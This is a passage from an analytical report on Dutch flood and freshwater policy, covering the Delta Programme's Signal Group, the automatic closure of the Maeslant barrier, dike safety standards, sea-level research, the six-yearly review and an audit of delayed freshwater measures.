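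In 2018, the synthetic series suggested that a fall in average summer flow would become visible around 2035 to 2045. The signal therefore seems to have come at least ten years early. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tests and rivers, and pooling ten rivers can reveal a trend sooner. The evidence for the Rhine alone is weaker, with only a "possible" downward trend in its average summer flow.

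The size of the change is more worrying. Petersen and colleagues place the Rhine's current summer trend at or below the low end of the range that a dry, middle-of-the-road scenario gives for 2050. They add that people may have caused part of the decline by taking more water from the rivers. The advice was to check whether other drought indicators were also changing faster than expected, and whether the programme should adjust its scenarios and bring freshwater measures forward. This is roughly what Haasnoot and colleagues meant by a signal, but even here the group named no flow at which the measures would have to start.

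High flows showed no rising trend across the ten rivers, though the Rhine's average winter flow may be increasing. Extreme floods are so rare that decades of measurements may contain too few to show a change, so the lack of a trend doesn't mean that the flood risk is stable. The group recommended finding out when a clearer signal could be expected.

The advice on climate tipping points involves even less measurement. Part of it concerned the possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water towards Europe. The group cited a Danish study that put the tipping point somewhere between 2025 and 2095, and noted that other specialists had strongly criticised it. If the circulation collapsed, the Netherlands could cool by about half a degree per decade, after 40 years of warming almost as fast. A planner can't prepare for both warming and cooling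 with one sequence of measures. The group recommended adding such futures to the next scenarios and setting up permanent monitoring for signs that a tipping point is near. This is sensible, but Haasnoot and colleagues had the least confidence in early signals for abrupt changes like these.

### What the 2022 evaluation found

In March 2022, the group's secretary, a member of the commissioner's staff, commissioned an external evaluation on the group's behalf. Arthur Petersen and Jitske van Popering-Verkerk studied documents and interviewed 15 people from the programme, the group, research institutes and the ministry. They also sent a survey to between 3,500 and 4,000 people through the programme's newsletter, and 152 (about 4%) completed it. The evaluators discussed their approach and a draft report with the group.

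One interviewee called the Signal Group "the best-kept secret in The Hague". Of 152 survey respondents, 101 did not know the group and only 18 had read its latest advice. People who answer such a survey are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it, so actual awareness and readership were likely lower. Most respondents who gave an opinion on the advice were satisfied with it, but too few had read it for this to mean much.

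The group's mandate was also unclear to many of those involved. The yearly programmes described its task in some detail, but the interviewees' ideas of what it should be ranged from a national version of the UN climate panel to an informal club for the commissioner to talk to. Six of the 15, mostly people who dealt with the group from a distance, seriously doubted its added value in its current form. Another six thought it needed only small improvements, and others wanted to give it much more weight. None of the interviewees doubted that someone needed to look out for signals.

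The more damaging finding is that the group never systematically tracked the signposts. The programme had announced these indicators under eight headings in 2018 and had international experts review them, but the group's dashboard did not show them. One member said that a fixed list had proved too rigid to deal with current events. Another said that a few large indicators had been enough in the early years. Both explanations are reasonable, but without a consistent series of observations it is hard to notice the slow trends that the system was designed to detect.

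Part of the reason was a lack of time and money. Members took part alongside their normal jobs, and their institutes could claim at most 10,000 euros per member, for extra work only. Several interviewees described it as volunteer work. The chair did much of the writing. Some survey respondents complained that they could not find the evidence behind the group's statements. One researcher said that none of the members was an expert on Antarctica, although sea-level rise was their most prominent subject.

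The evaluation also found no direct link between the group and the six-yearly review. The first review, completed in 2020, took place largely without the group's involvement. The group commented briefly on the list of developments the review would consider, and the programme checked, on the group's advice, whether plans for a million new homes required stricter flood protection standards. They did not, because the number fell within the existing scenarios. The group had no formal part in the result, and most interviewees preferred to keep it that way.

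An official at the ministry said the group's signals were not always welcome, because they sometimes fitted badly into a policy process already under way or there was no money to act on them. The official also found it awkward that the commissioner could give opinions on everything without carrying political responsibility. The 2018 paper listed a connection to institutions as one criterion for a good signpost. By that standard, a better indicator would not have helped much, because there was no official with a budget and a reason to respond.

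### A lighter group

The commissioner, by then Co Verdaas, responded to each of the 22 recommendations in March 2024. In these decisions, Deltacommissaris (2024), he chose a "light" form of organisation and confirmed that the group was there to advise him. The main changes were:

- A core group of four now runs the work. Its members from outside the commissioner's staff serve four-year terms, which he can renew once.
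- Other experts can write or review parts of the advice.
- The group stopped keeping its own dashboard and relies on data that others collect.
- It looks permanently at society and government as well as the physical environment. The national institutes for social research and for public health have since joined.

He kept the group separate from the six-yearly review and did little to address the shortage of time. The evaluators had suggested giving core members at least one day a week, but he answered that a light group would not need much more time than before. Clearer agreements on payment would apply only to the core group and outside contributors.

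It is hard to say whether the group works better as a result. The 2024 advice comes with separate background papers by named experts, which addresses the complaint about missing evidence. The tests on ten rivers are also more systematic than a dashboard that nobody maintained. However, the group gave no advice in 2023, and in December 2025 the latest advice listed on the Delta Programme's website was from 2024. If that list was complete, the group formally advised the commissioner only once in three years, while the programme was preparing its second six-yearly review. The evaluators had suggested skipping years with nothing to report, but an outsider cannot tell whether the group skipped a year because nothing happened or because nobody had time to look.

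The reform also left the work to a small group of people. Petersen led the evaluation and then became chair in January 2024, after van den Hurk left for a post at the UN climate panel. Susan van ’t Klooster co-wrote the 2018 paper, assisted with the evaluation and is now in the core group. They know the subject very well, and the Netherlands has few such experts, but the people best placed to judge the new arrangement are also responsible for it. An earlier evaluation had warned the "delta community" against becoming inward-looking.

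### Checking whether the work gets done

The Delta Programme split its monitoring into two lines in 2016, following PBL's proposals. One covers the progress and results of the programme's measures. The other is anticipatory and covers outside developments, which the Signal Group analyses. It does not show whether the planned measures are being built. Those responsible for each line were to compare findings once a year to see whether the programme was on schedule and still on the right course.

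PBL has a seat in the Signal Group. It also checks progress on the national climate adaptation strategy and, every two years, on the government's national land-use strategy. After the 2022 advice on housing, Glas asked PBL for better data on how much construction there is in areas that may flood or are sinking. The Delta Commissioner expected the next check on the land-use strategy to show how far the country had come in climate-proofing its land use.

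This work is easier in some ways. An official can count the dikes that meet the standard, while a change in the climate may take decades to distinguish from natural variation. It is also more uncomfortable for the authorities, because they are responsible for delayed projects but not for falling river levels. Some interviewees wanted PBL to do both tasks. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk disagreed because they thought a small, flexible group suited the programme better than a large planning agency.

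If the tasks remain separate, the yearly comparison of their results is important. The 2024 river study suggested that low flows were falling faster than the programme's scenarios assumed. A year later, the programme reported little progress on fresh water and many delays. Someone who saw only one of these findings might think that there was still time to adapt, or that the delays would do little harm. Together, they suggest that the freshwater work is behind schedule and that the problem it addresses is developing sooner than expected.

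## What happens after a signal

Dutch authorities have agreed on some of their responses to warnings in advance and left others open. Near Rotterdam, a computer closes a storm surge barrier when the forecast water level passes a set height. When a dike becomes too weak, the law obliges its manager to act, but the work can take years. When the Signal Group warned in 2017 that the sea might rise faster than planned for, nobody had agreed on a response in advance, and the government responded with research.

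### A barrier that closes by itself

The Maeslant barrier closes when the forecast water level exceeds 3 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, further inland. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, closing requires no human intervention, but an operational team watches the process and can take over.

The barrier closed in this way on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia. *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) gives the times.

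| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | The computer pages the operational team |
| About 03:00 | The team is in place; the computer expects to close the barrier at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping and has two hours to do so |
| 18:30 | The shipping signals turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out into the channel |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
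| Just before 05:00 the next day | Ships can pass again |

The computer controlled the whole closure. The team stood by in case it broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision, and neither happened. The sea outside the barrier peaked at 3.13 metres at 22:20, while the water at Rotterdam rose no higher than 2.44 metres.

The case was close, as Rijkswaterstaat's forecasters expected that morning that the water at Rotterdam would reach exactly 3.00 metres if the barrier stayed open. If officials had been free to choose, the port could have made a reasonable argument for keeping the channel open, and the forecasts were not precise enough to settle it. Rijkswaterstaat's norm allows forecast errors of up to 65 centimetres, and in this storm the forecasts along the coast ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 too high. Automatic closure still makes sense because an unnecessary closure interrupts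 shipping for about ten hours, while a missed one could flood a densely populated region.

Storms have seldom closed the barrier. The first time was on 8 and 9 November 2007, when the sea outside stood at 3.16 metres (Odé, 2007). That is slightly higher than in 2023, but Zijderveld and colleagues describe the 2023 closure as the first automatic one at the normal closing level. So in 2007 either people gave the order or a different level applied. Rijkswaterstaat also closes the barrier once a year as a test. One test halted shipping for longer than the storm did, from 12:50 on a Saturday until 04:25 on Sunday, according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*.

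The closing level is a compromise between flood protection and the port. According to the Watersnoodmuseum's *Maeslant Storm Surge Barrier*, the design competition required the barrier to close at 3 metres, but no more than once or twice in ten years. This leaves people outside the dikes exposed to some flooding. In October 2026, during a weekend with two storms, the water rose about 40 centimetres above a quay in Vlaardingen, west of Rotterdam. In Hart van Nederland's *40 centimeter water boven kade in Vlaardingen* (2026), a local brewer says that he has trouble whenever the water passes 2.20 metres and that this time it reached 2.37, which is still well below 3 metres. A lower closing level would keep his cellar dry more often, but it would also stop more ships.

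The response to a fixed trigger also depends on machinery that works. The legal standard allows the Maeslant barrier to fail in one out of 100 closures. At that rate, it would fail about once in 1,000 years if it had to close every ten years, but about once in 100 years if a higher sea forced it to close every year.

The equipment is also ageing. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026) reports that two of the country's six storm surge barriers did not meet their legal requirements in 2025, and that Rijkswaterstaat rated their overall condition as "moderate" for the first time. Harold van Waveren, the agency's senior adviser on flood safety, said that maintenance was behind schedule and that the Maeslant barrier's software was due for replacement. Odé had written in 2007 that the control system would need replacing between 2012 and 2015, so the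 problem was foreseeable. Van Waveren added that much had improved since the assessment, and that staff can override the software and close a barrier by hand.

Even an automatic response needs continued funding. Although the closing rule does not come up for debate with each storm, the maintenance budget does every year.

### Dikes with two legal limits

Dikes have to be strengthened long before a storm arrives. Since 2017, every stretch of the main flood defences has had two legal values, each an annual chance of flooding. The stricter one is the signal value. When the chance of flooding rises above it, the dike's manager, usually a water board, has to report this to the minister, and preparations to strengthen the dike should begin. The other value, the lower limit, is the highest chance of flooding that the law permits, and the manager has to keep the dike within it.

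The Grebbedijk, for example, is a dike of about five kilometres along the Rhine between Wageningen and Rhenen. If it broke, water could flow through the low valley behind it as far as Amersfoort. Its signal value is therefore very strict, at 1 in 100,000 a year, and its lower limit is 1 in 30,000. Over 50 years, the chance of a flood would be about 0.05% at the signal value and 0.17% at the lower limit.

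The gap between the signal value and the lower limit is meant to give the manager time. How much time depends on how fast the dike weakens relative to the water it must hold back. If the yearly chance of a flood grew by 2% a year, it would reach the lower limit about 61 years after the signal value, and at 5% a year, about 25 years after.

Managers have to assess their dikes at least once every 12 years. If the Grebbedijk crossed its signal value just after an assessment, almost 12 of those 25 years could pass before anyone found out. That would leave about 13 years for work that can take more than ten. The two values work well for slow deterioration, but they leave little spare time if conditions worsen quickly or a project runs late.

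They also assume that a dike starts out in good condition, but the first national assessment under the new standards, which ran from 2017 to 2022, found that many dikes did not meet those standards. The standards had become stricter in many places, and engineers had learned more about how water seeping under a dike can undermine it. The signal value could not serve as an early warning for a dike that was already past its lower limit when the law took effect. Such dikes became part of a backlog that the authorities aim to clear by 2050.

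The state and the water boards pay for this work together through the Flood Protection Programme, which puts the most urgent projects first. The assessment has already established that a dike matters, so the water board doesn't have to persuade a minister from scratch. It may still have to wait for its turn, permits or a contractor.

The Delta Programme's figure of 82% progress towards 2050 refers to basic protection, the standard that nobody behind the dikes should run a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 a year of dying in a flood. The figure is not the share of dikes that comply with the law, because dikes must meet stricter standards where a flood could kill many people at once or do great economic damage.

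The work will continue after 2050. In *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, minister Karremans wrote that with 1 metre of sea-level rise, 60% of the main defences, more than 2,100 kilometres, would have to be higher and wider than in 2050. Higher river flows and sinking land would require further strengthening even without sea-level rise.

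The standards moved from the Water Act to the system of the Environment and Planning Act in January 2024. The lower limit is now called an "environmental value" and the signal value a "signalling parameter". *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), an official evaluation of barriers and other defences in front of the dikes, uses these terms. The numbers are now in a government decree, which a cabinet can amend without passing a new act, although it has to show parliament the draft first. This makes the standards easier to tighten when new research warrants it, but also easier to relax.

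The flood protection standards still need to be checked from time to time, because they limit the probability of a flood and not the harm it would cause. A town can double in size, for example, while the dike protecting it still meets its standard. De Bruijn and Stouten (2025), in *Herijking klimaatrisico's*, expect climate change, subsidence, and social and economic developments to increase flood risk, especially if the country does not adapt.

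### The warning about the sea

Neither kind of rule applied when experts began to expect sea level to rise faster. The Signal Group brought up higher scenarios for 2100 in its first advice in July 2017. The Delta Programme published the group's findings that September as *DP2018 B Findings of the Signal Group* (2017), and the group warned again of a faster rise in 2018.

The minister and the commissioner responded by commissioning the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme, which ran for six years. Researchers examined how well the existing dikes, barriers, beaches and freshwater supply would hold up if the sea rose by fixed amounts, from half a metre to 5 metres. In 2019 they chose to start from heights instead of climate scenarios, the same reversal that Kwadijk and colleagues had proposed. This proved useful when Karremans closed the programme on 19 June 2026, while revised emission scenarios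 were in the news. He could tell parliament that the revisions might change when the sea would reach a given height, but not the effects of reaching it.

The letter gives these consequences:

| Sea-level rise | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 m | Draining water into the sea by gravity already becomes harder |
| From 0.4 m | IJmuiden eventually depends entirely on pumps |
| From 0.6 m | The present storm surge barriers close more often |
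| 0.8 to 1.0 m | The Afsluitdijk eventually depends entirely on pumps |
| Above 0.5 m | The sea adds noticeably to the salt problem, which until then comes mainly from drought and low rivers |
| At least 3 m | The present approach to flood protection can still cope, technically |
| 5 m | Adding sand still protects the coast, but takes far more sand |

The programme's main conclusion on flooding, which had already appeared in a 2023 interim report, was therefore reassuring. But it holds only if the country has enough space, sand, clay, money and people for the work. In the letter, the minister warns that other uses of the North Sea are putting pressure on the space for extracting sand. Less than three months later, Verdaas asked for money.

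The conclusion for fresh water was that local measures can limit the rise in salinity but not prevent it, so some land use will have to change.

### Built, reserved or only studied

In 2024, Harbers, then the infrastructure minister, wrote to parliament that the second phase of the research would look at the order and timing of future decisions. By mid-2026, the authorities had gone beyond research in a few areas.

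| Response | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stronger dikes, maintenance of barriers, sand on the coast | Continuing under existing policy |
| Dikes that builders can enlarge later | Tried in three projects; the ministry is considering how to use the results more widely |
| Land next to dikes for future reinforcement | Authorities agreed in December 2024 to update the reserved strips, and had begun to work this out |
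| Sand in the North Sea | In the draft national land-use strategy of 2025; details still to come |
| Letting land rise along with the sea, moving with the water, building seawards, or closing the river mouths | Only studied, as options for after 2100 |

The letter mentions no new barrier, dam or pumping station built because of the warning, and the dikes under construction would have been needed anyway. The clearest physical result is three experiments in building a dike that leaves room for the next one.

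The minister intends to put the next policy steps in the National Water Programme for 2028–2033. According to a later government letter on 1848.nl, a draft is due to go to parliament in early 2027, and the final version is due at the end of that year. If the government keeps to this schedule, ten years will have passed between the Signal Group's first advice and the adoption of a national plan that incorporates the results.

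### Was study the right response?

According to the letter, the Maeslant barrier and the barrier in the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in the south-west, will probably need replacing between 2070 and 2100 because of their age. The sea will probably have risen by about 70 centimetres by then, but that alone would not force a replacement.

The Maeslant barrier took ten years from decision to operation. If a successor took as long, the authorities would have to decide by 2060 to have it working by 2070. If it took 30 years, they would have to decide by 2040. Either way, they could do six years of research and still have at least 14 years left to decide. If they had designed a new barrier in 2018, they might have chosen its dimensions from forecasts that were already changing.

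The answer is different if the successor is a reorganisation of the whole region rather than a single barrier, with new locks, higher dikes and perhaps a port behind or in front of a dam. The Delta Works took nearly 45 years. Counting back that far from 2070 gives 2025, so preparation would already be slightly late.

Karremans also wrote that sea-level rise does not require a decision this century on changing the present strategy of barriers that open and close. This is correct about when the strategy fails, but it may mislead readers about when the country has to choose. A barrier completed in 2070 and designed for 100 years would still be in use in 2170. The second Delta Committee considered a rise of 2 to 4 metres by 2200 a plausible upper limit, and at about 2 metres permanent closure of the Nieuwe Waterweg could become an issue. Approving an ordinary replacement in the 2040s or 2050s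 will therefore also be a decision about the next century. The government's expert network on flood safety recommended analysing several strategies over the next 100 to 150 years, which would cover that period.

Waiting for research was hardest to justify in decisions about reserving land. A government can release a reserved strip beside a dike if the sea rises slowly, but it can hardly remove houses built there. The authorities could also see that the defences would need more room without knowing whether they could cope with 3 metres of sea-level rise or 5. Yet the agreement to update the reservations came more than seven years after the first warning.

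Drainage was also more urgent than the barriers. Drainage at IJmuiden reaches its limit at 0.4 metres of sea level rise, before the barriers start to close noticeably more often. The ageing pumps and sluices there need replacing anyway, so the government has to decide soon.

The research also helped by changing the question from whether the dikes could hold to who would have to give up land, fresh water or access to the sea. Karremans calls this a problem of distribution, since the benefits go to the country as a whole while the burdens differ by region and sector. Engineers can't settle that with more research, and the longer the government treats it as a matter for study, the more of it will be decided by what people build in the meantime.

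### When the answer is another agenda item

The sea-level warning at least led to a programme with a budget and an end date. The Signal Group's advice of 10 November 2022 had a weaker result. It dealt with erratic weather, building in unsuitable places and society's ability to cope. The steering group discussed it on 1 December and praised it, and Peter Glas, then commissioner, replied formally on 30 June 2023.

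In the reply, published by the Deltacommissaris, Glas promised to put erratic weather on the agenda of two consultative bodies on flood safety and water crises. He said he would ask the safety regions, which organise emergency services, to map what each area needs in a crisis and hold regular exercises. On housing, he supported adding land height to a national atlas of climate effects. On society's ability to cope, he would seek a connection with another institute's study of inequality.

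Some of these steps may have been useful, and the advice had named the organisation that should take up each point, which many advisory reports don't do. But the safety regions do not work for the commissioner, so he could only ask them to act. The reply sets no deadline for any of the exercises or maps and states no amount of money, so a year later an outsider would have struggled to tell whether the response had succeeded.

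The signals themselves partly explain this. A computer can act on a water level of 3 metres, and a water board can act on a flood probability, but a growing distance between households and the government has no obvious equivalent response. Still, Glas could have asked the safety regions to answer by a set date, even if he couldn't enforce it.

### The six-yearly review

Warnings without an agreed response eventually go to a review held every six years. The Delta Programme's participating authorities use it to reassess the delta decisions on national subjects and the preferred strategy for each region. They completed the first review in 2020 and included its proposals in the 2021 programme.

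The programme's rule between reviews is "yearly if necessary, six-yearly if possible". Authorities should normally be able to rely on the main decisions for six years, because a municipality can't plan a new district, and a water board can't plan a series of dikes, if the strategy changes every September. But if something important happens, authorities should not wait for the next review, and can act through the yearly programme.

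The sea-level warning was an early test of this rule. It came three years before the first review was complete, and the authorities used that time to start research while leaving the main decisions in place. The Signal Group's recommendations for that review appeared in September 2019 as the Delta Programme's *DP2020 A Signal Group recommendations in the context of the six-year review*.

The rule is sensible, but it does not define "necessary". The signal value provides a test for dikes, but the commissioner and the steering group have to use their judgment when the development is a new estimate of how fast Antarctica is losing ice. They are also the people who would have to reopen agreements that took years to reach, so they have an understandable reason to find that a development can wait.

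The second review also took more than three years of the six-year cycle. HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a statement by the water board for the area north of Amsterdam, dates its start to mid-2023, and Verdaas presented the review on 7 September 2026. Evidence that appears late in a review, after the regions have negotiated their strategies, is probably difficult to include.

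According to HHNK, the second review sorted the existing choices into four groups: those that can stay as they are, those that could be improved, those that have to change, and those for which the authorities should prepare an alternative without choosing it yet. The review did this for the period until 2050 and for 2100 and beyond. This is more useful than a general verdict on the strategy because a water board can see which parts of its plans it can still rely on.

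### A course that is "no option"

The review nevertheless concluded overall that continuing on the present course was not an option, and the Deltaprogramma page about it calls for a transition in several areas. At first sight this contradicts Karremans, who had written to parliament in June that the present protection strategy could last for a long time.

The minister's reassurance concerned dikes and barriers holding back the sea, while the review also covered drought, salt, heavy rain and land use, where problems are already visible. When Verdaas presented the review, he pointed to that summer's water shortages. He told the cabinet that the Netherlands is famous for its water management but that this alone will not be enough, and that the necessary changes will affect how people live (Deltaprogramma published the message). The June letter had also acknowledged that land use would have to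 adapt to saltier water.

Behind the new course is the conclusion that works in the main rivers, lakes and coastal defences remain useful but cannot solve everything. Regional water systems and land-use planning have to contribute more. Deltaprogramma (2026), the online summary of the 2027 programme, shows what this means for each subject:

- For flood safety, the authorities will continue to strengthen dikes, reserve space along all large waters, keep sand available, and set out the choices for when the storm surge barriers reach the end of their life in the second half of the century.
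- For fresh water, they will increase the supply in the IJsselmeer step by step, use river water where it is needed most, and make expected shortages public, with targets for how much water should be available.
- For land use, they will set specific goals for climate adaptation, monitor progress, and work on permanent funding.

Much of this intensifies what the programme was already doing. The targets for water availability could make the greatest difference. If the authorities state how much water a region can count on, farmers and companies can decide whether to invest there, and everyone can see when the supply falls short. Such targets would give fresh water something closer to the legal standards that dikes already have. But a target without a duty attached would be weaker than those standards, because nobody would have to act when the supply failed to meet it.

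The water board HHNK supported the conclusion. Its board members wanted more effort on climate-proof land use, and investment in the IJsselmeer and in a route for bringing Rhine water through the IJssel. They also acknowledged that money was limited. This support is encouraging for Verdaas, but it is easy to give before anyone has decided who will pay.

The review introduced a "development agenda" and an accompanying "knowledge agenda" for decisions that are not yet necessary or possible. They are meant to prepare the country in time for large choices, such as those about extreme sea-level rise or changes in the river system. A third agenda is meant to ensure that the state, provinces, municipalities and water boards adopt their agreements in their own policies and carry them out.

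These agendas are better than waiting for the next review, as long as they set a deadline for each decision and name the body that has to make it. The pathways method makes this possible. For the Maeslant barrier, the authorities could agree now to choose a type of successor by 2040, or sooner if the expected sea level rise by 2100 passed a stated figure. They could still choose any successor, but others would notice if they postponed the choice.

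The review also looked at sudden large changes. One of its supporting studies, "Wat als" ("What if"), explores how to prepare for possible "game changers". The idea builds on Deltares' *Deltascenario's 2024*, which has a chapter of "what if" developments, separate from the regular scenarios that planners use to test their measures. These developments include an extreme acceleration of sea-level rise, extreme weather, changes in how upstream countries use their land and water, and farming reforms.

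Separating the extreme scenarios from the regular ones is reasonable, because a plan that had to work for every extreme would be unaffordable. But planners may then read the chapter on extremes and still design only for the regular scenarios. Preparation for a game changer has to consist mostly of things that are useful in advance and cheap to keep ready, such as land kept free, tested designs and an agreement on who will decide. If a sudden change came a year after a review, the authorities would have to use the yearly process, and they have not yet shown that it can change a main decision quickly.

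## Did the design protect flood policy from elections?

The Delta Programme has survived every change of government since 2012. This is evidence for its design only if elections would otherwise have harmed the programme, and Dutch parties might have kept funding dikes anyway. A programme can also continue formally while its measures fall years behind schedule.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in each county over the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

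In the United States, disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points there. One extra vote was estimated to cost about $27,000 in relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

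This was probably a poor bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The statistical range for the first figure is roughly $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. They note that the next project would probably return less than the ones already built.

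The study gives little support to the usual explanation for such results, which is that voters are impatient. Voters did not reward even preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term. They seemed to respond to who received the money. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. If that is right, dikes are at a political disadvantage both because their benefits come late and because nobody receives money from them directly. A commissioner with a seven-year term and a fund with a long planning period can help with the delay but not with the lack of direct payments.

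The study is a limited guide to the Netherlands, where cabinets are coalitions and voters have no single party to thank or blame. Voters who do not reward prevention may still favour it, but choose a government for other reasons. In that case they would not punish a government for building dikes, and the only problem would be that it has little to gain.

Some Dutch evidence suggests that prevention did lose out before the Delta Act. *Designing a century ahead*, an article about the programme's origins, reports that a request for 500 million euros for climate adaptation, part of a 20 billion investment proposal, never reached the negotiating table during the coalition talks of early 2007. Researchers and officials did secure 50 million for a research programme, provided that the users of the research matched it. By then, many people in water management already agreed that "something should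 be done", but not on what, and their agreement was not enough to get a place in the budget. This is a single episode, and the proposal was never formally made, so it shows how easily adaptation could be left out rather than that any party opposed it.

### Six cabinets

Since the Act took effect, the Netherlands has had five parliamentary elections and six cabinets.

| Cabinet | Parties at the start | Events in the Delta Programme |
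|---|---|---|
| Rutte I, 2010–2012 | Right-wing liberals (VVD) and Christian Democrats, with support from the far-right PVV | The Delta Act takes effect |
| Rutte II, 2012–2017 | VVD and Labour | The cabinet adopts the delta decisions; the new flood standards take effect |
| Rutte III, 2017–2022 | VVD, Christian Democrats, progressive liberals (D66) and a small Christian party | The authorities set a freshwater goal for 2050 and complete the first six-yearly review |
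| Rutte IV, 2022–2024 | The same four | The second review starts; the flood standards move to a government decree |
| Schoof, 2024–2026 | PVV, VVD, the farmers' party BBB and a new centrist party | The cabinet agrees to review long-term funding but sets no date |
| Jetten, since 2026 | D66, Christian Democrats and VVD | The second review concludes that the present course is "no option" |

The design's hardest test so far came under the Schoof cabinet, when Barry Madlener of the PVV became the minister responsible for the Delta Programme. The PVV had campaigned in 2023 to scrap Dutch climate policy, but it had also said it wanted to raise dikes where necessary, so it had no obvious reason to attack the programme. Madlener submitted the next edition to parliament on time. A party that wanted to spend less on flood defences would have been a harder test, but none has run the ministry.

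Caretaker periods are a better test of the duty to submit the programme every year, because cabinets that have resigned usually leave contentious matters to their successors, as happened with the Delta bill itself in 2010. Of the fifteen editions submitted between 2012 and 2026, five came from caretaker cabinets, in 2012, 2017, 2021, 2023 and 2025. The cabinet's letter with the 2026 edition, published by Deltaprogramma, cites the article of the Water Act that requires the submission. Because the programme is tied to budget day, cabinets had little room to postpone it.

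The goals were also stable. By 2050, everyone behind the dikes should have basic protection and the country should be resilient to water shortages. The Deltaprogramma site for the 2027 edition still gives both goals, under a cabinet that took office long after other parties had agreed on them. The flood standards did change in 2017, but because engineers and economists had recalculated the risks rather than because a new coalition had promised to relax them. Funding was the least stable part. Cabinets kept the fund and let it grow in cash terms, but they also withheld compensation for inflation and moved money between years and purposes.

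Stable goals have not brought fast progress. According to Deltaprogramma's summary of the 2026 edition, 80% of the people concerned had basic protection in 2020, and 83% should have it in 2030, an increase of about 251,000 people. To protect the remaining 17% by 2050, the authorities would have to work almost three times as fast after 2030. Progress may come in jumps, because one finished dike can protect a whole region. Still, every cabinet can easily endorse a 2050 goal when most of the work falls to later cabinets.

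### What the auditors found about fresh water

The most detailed evidence on delivery is a study of the freshwater programme by the court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), published on 3 September 2026. It concentrated on the first phase, from 2015 to 2021. The authorities had chosen that phase's measures partly because they were easy. Many were already planned or fitted in with work under way.

The auditors examined 28 measures, leaving out research and pilot projects. Rijkswaterstaat was responsible for 15 of them, in the main rivers and lakes, and regional authorities for the other 13. Nearly three quarters of the 28 measures ran late. The auditors calculated an average delay of 3 years in the main water system and 2.4 years in the regions. Carrying out a new decision on the water level of the IJsselmeer took five years longer than planned. Installing meters to measure the flow of the Neder-Rijn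 and Lek continuously, part of the monitoring that water managers depend on, took four years longer than planned.

The first phase as a whole will cost about 513 million euros, including forecasts for work still going on after 2021, against an estimate of 365 million. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that delayed measures nearly always cost more than planned, but did not think rising prices could adequately explain an overrun of 40%. Some of the overrun may have paid for extra work. In the sandy uplands of the south, a package of more than 100 small projects cost almost 50 million euros more than expected. People involved said they had carried out additional projects, but the auditors could not verify this.

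Lack of money in the Delta Fund was not the main reason for the slow start. By the end of 2021, the authorities had spent only 69% of the fund's planned contribution, about 101 million of 146 million euros. The ring-fence had kept other ministries from using the money, but the ministry and its partners did not have enough projects ready to spend it on.

The reasons were mostly ordinary. Some were outside the authorities' control, such as slow permits, contaminated soil and late deliveries. Others were within their control, including overly optimistic estimates and a lack of staff and expertise. The ministry had also never clearly ordered Rijkswaterstaat, its executive agency, to carry out the freshwater measures, so the agency left them out of its work schedule and other water projects took priority.

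Several of these causes combined at the Noordervaart, a canal meant to bring more water to vulnerable nature in the Peel. The ministry began with less money than an earlier study had said the project needed, and Rijkswaterstaat set no staff aside for it. Then one of the planned routes turned out to contain cultural heritage, and unexpected developments over nitrogen and chemical pollution added to the uncertainty. When the work went out to tender in 2022, a challenge to the award forced the ministry to start again. The budget has risen from 9 million to almost 23 million euros, and the work is still not finished.

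The auditors did not list elections among the causes they identified, although several took place during the first phase and its aftermath. The freshwater programme therefore seems to have been fairly well protected from changes of government but poorly protected from weak management within a single ministry. The two risks are not entirely separate, because a minister who cared more about drought could have given the order to Rijkswaterstaat.

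### The criticism and the minister's reply

The auditors' main criticism was that the minister gave too little direction to get the work done on time. They also criticised the goal itself, because nobody has defined what being "resilient" to water shortages in 2050 means and there are no interim targets. Nobody can therefore tell whether the programme is on schedule, or whether its measures and budget are sufficient. This also casts doubt on the Delta Programme's own estimate that it is about 10% of the way towards its freshwater goal, since progress towards an undefined goal is hard to measure.

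The yearly reports exposed less of the problem than one might expect. The names and contents of freshwater measures changed so often that the auditors could not tell how many there had been. The reports attributed delays mainly to unforeseen outside events and never mentioned poor estimates. The ministry never formally evaluated the first phase, so it missed some of the lessons for the second, which is also running late.

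Minister Karremans replied on 14 July 2026, before publication. He agreed that drought was a structural problem and that the goal had to become more concrete. He promised national goals in the water programme for 2028–2033, separate goals for each region, and milestones that the ministry would monitor. He also said he had tightened the orders to the organisations that do the work, and would check whether plans were feasible before estimating their costs. But he maintained that some outside events cannot be foreseen or influenced, and gave the Noordervaart tender as an example.

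He has a point about the tender, but it does not explain the inadequate starting budget or the missing staff, which came first. The auditors acknowledged that the ministry had already moved in the right direction for the third phase, in which several measures will have twelve years instead of six. The longer period makes the schedule more realistic, but it also makes a late measure harder to notice until most of a decade has passed.

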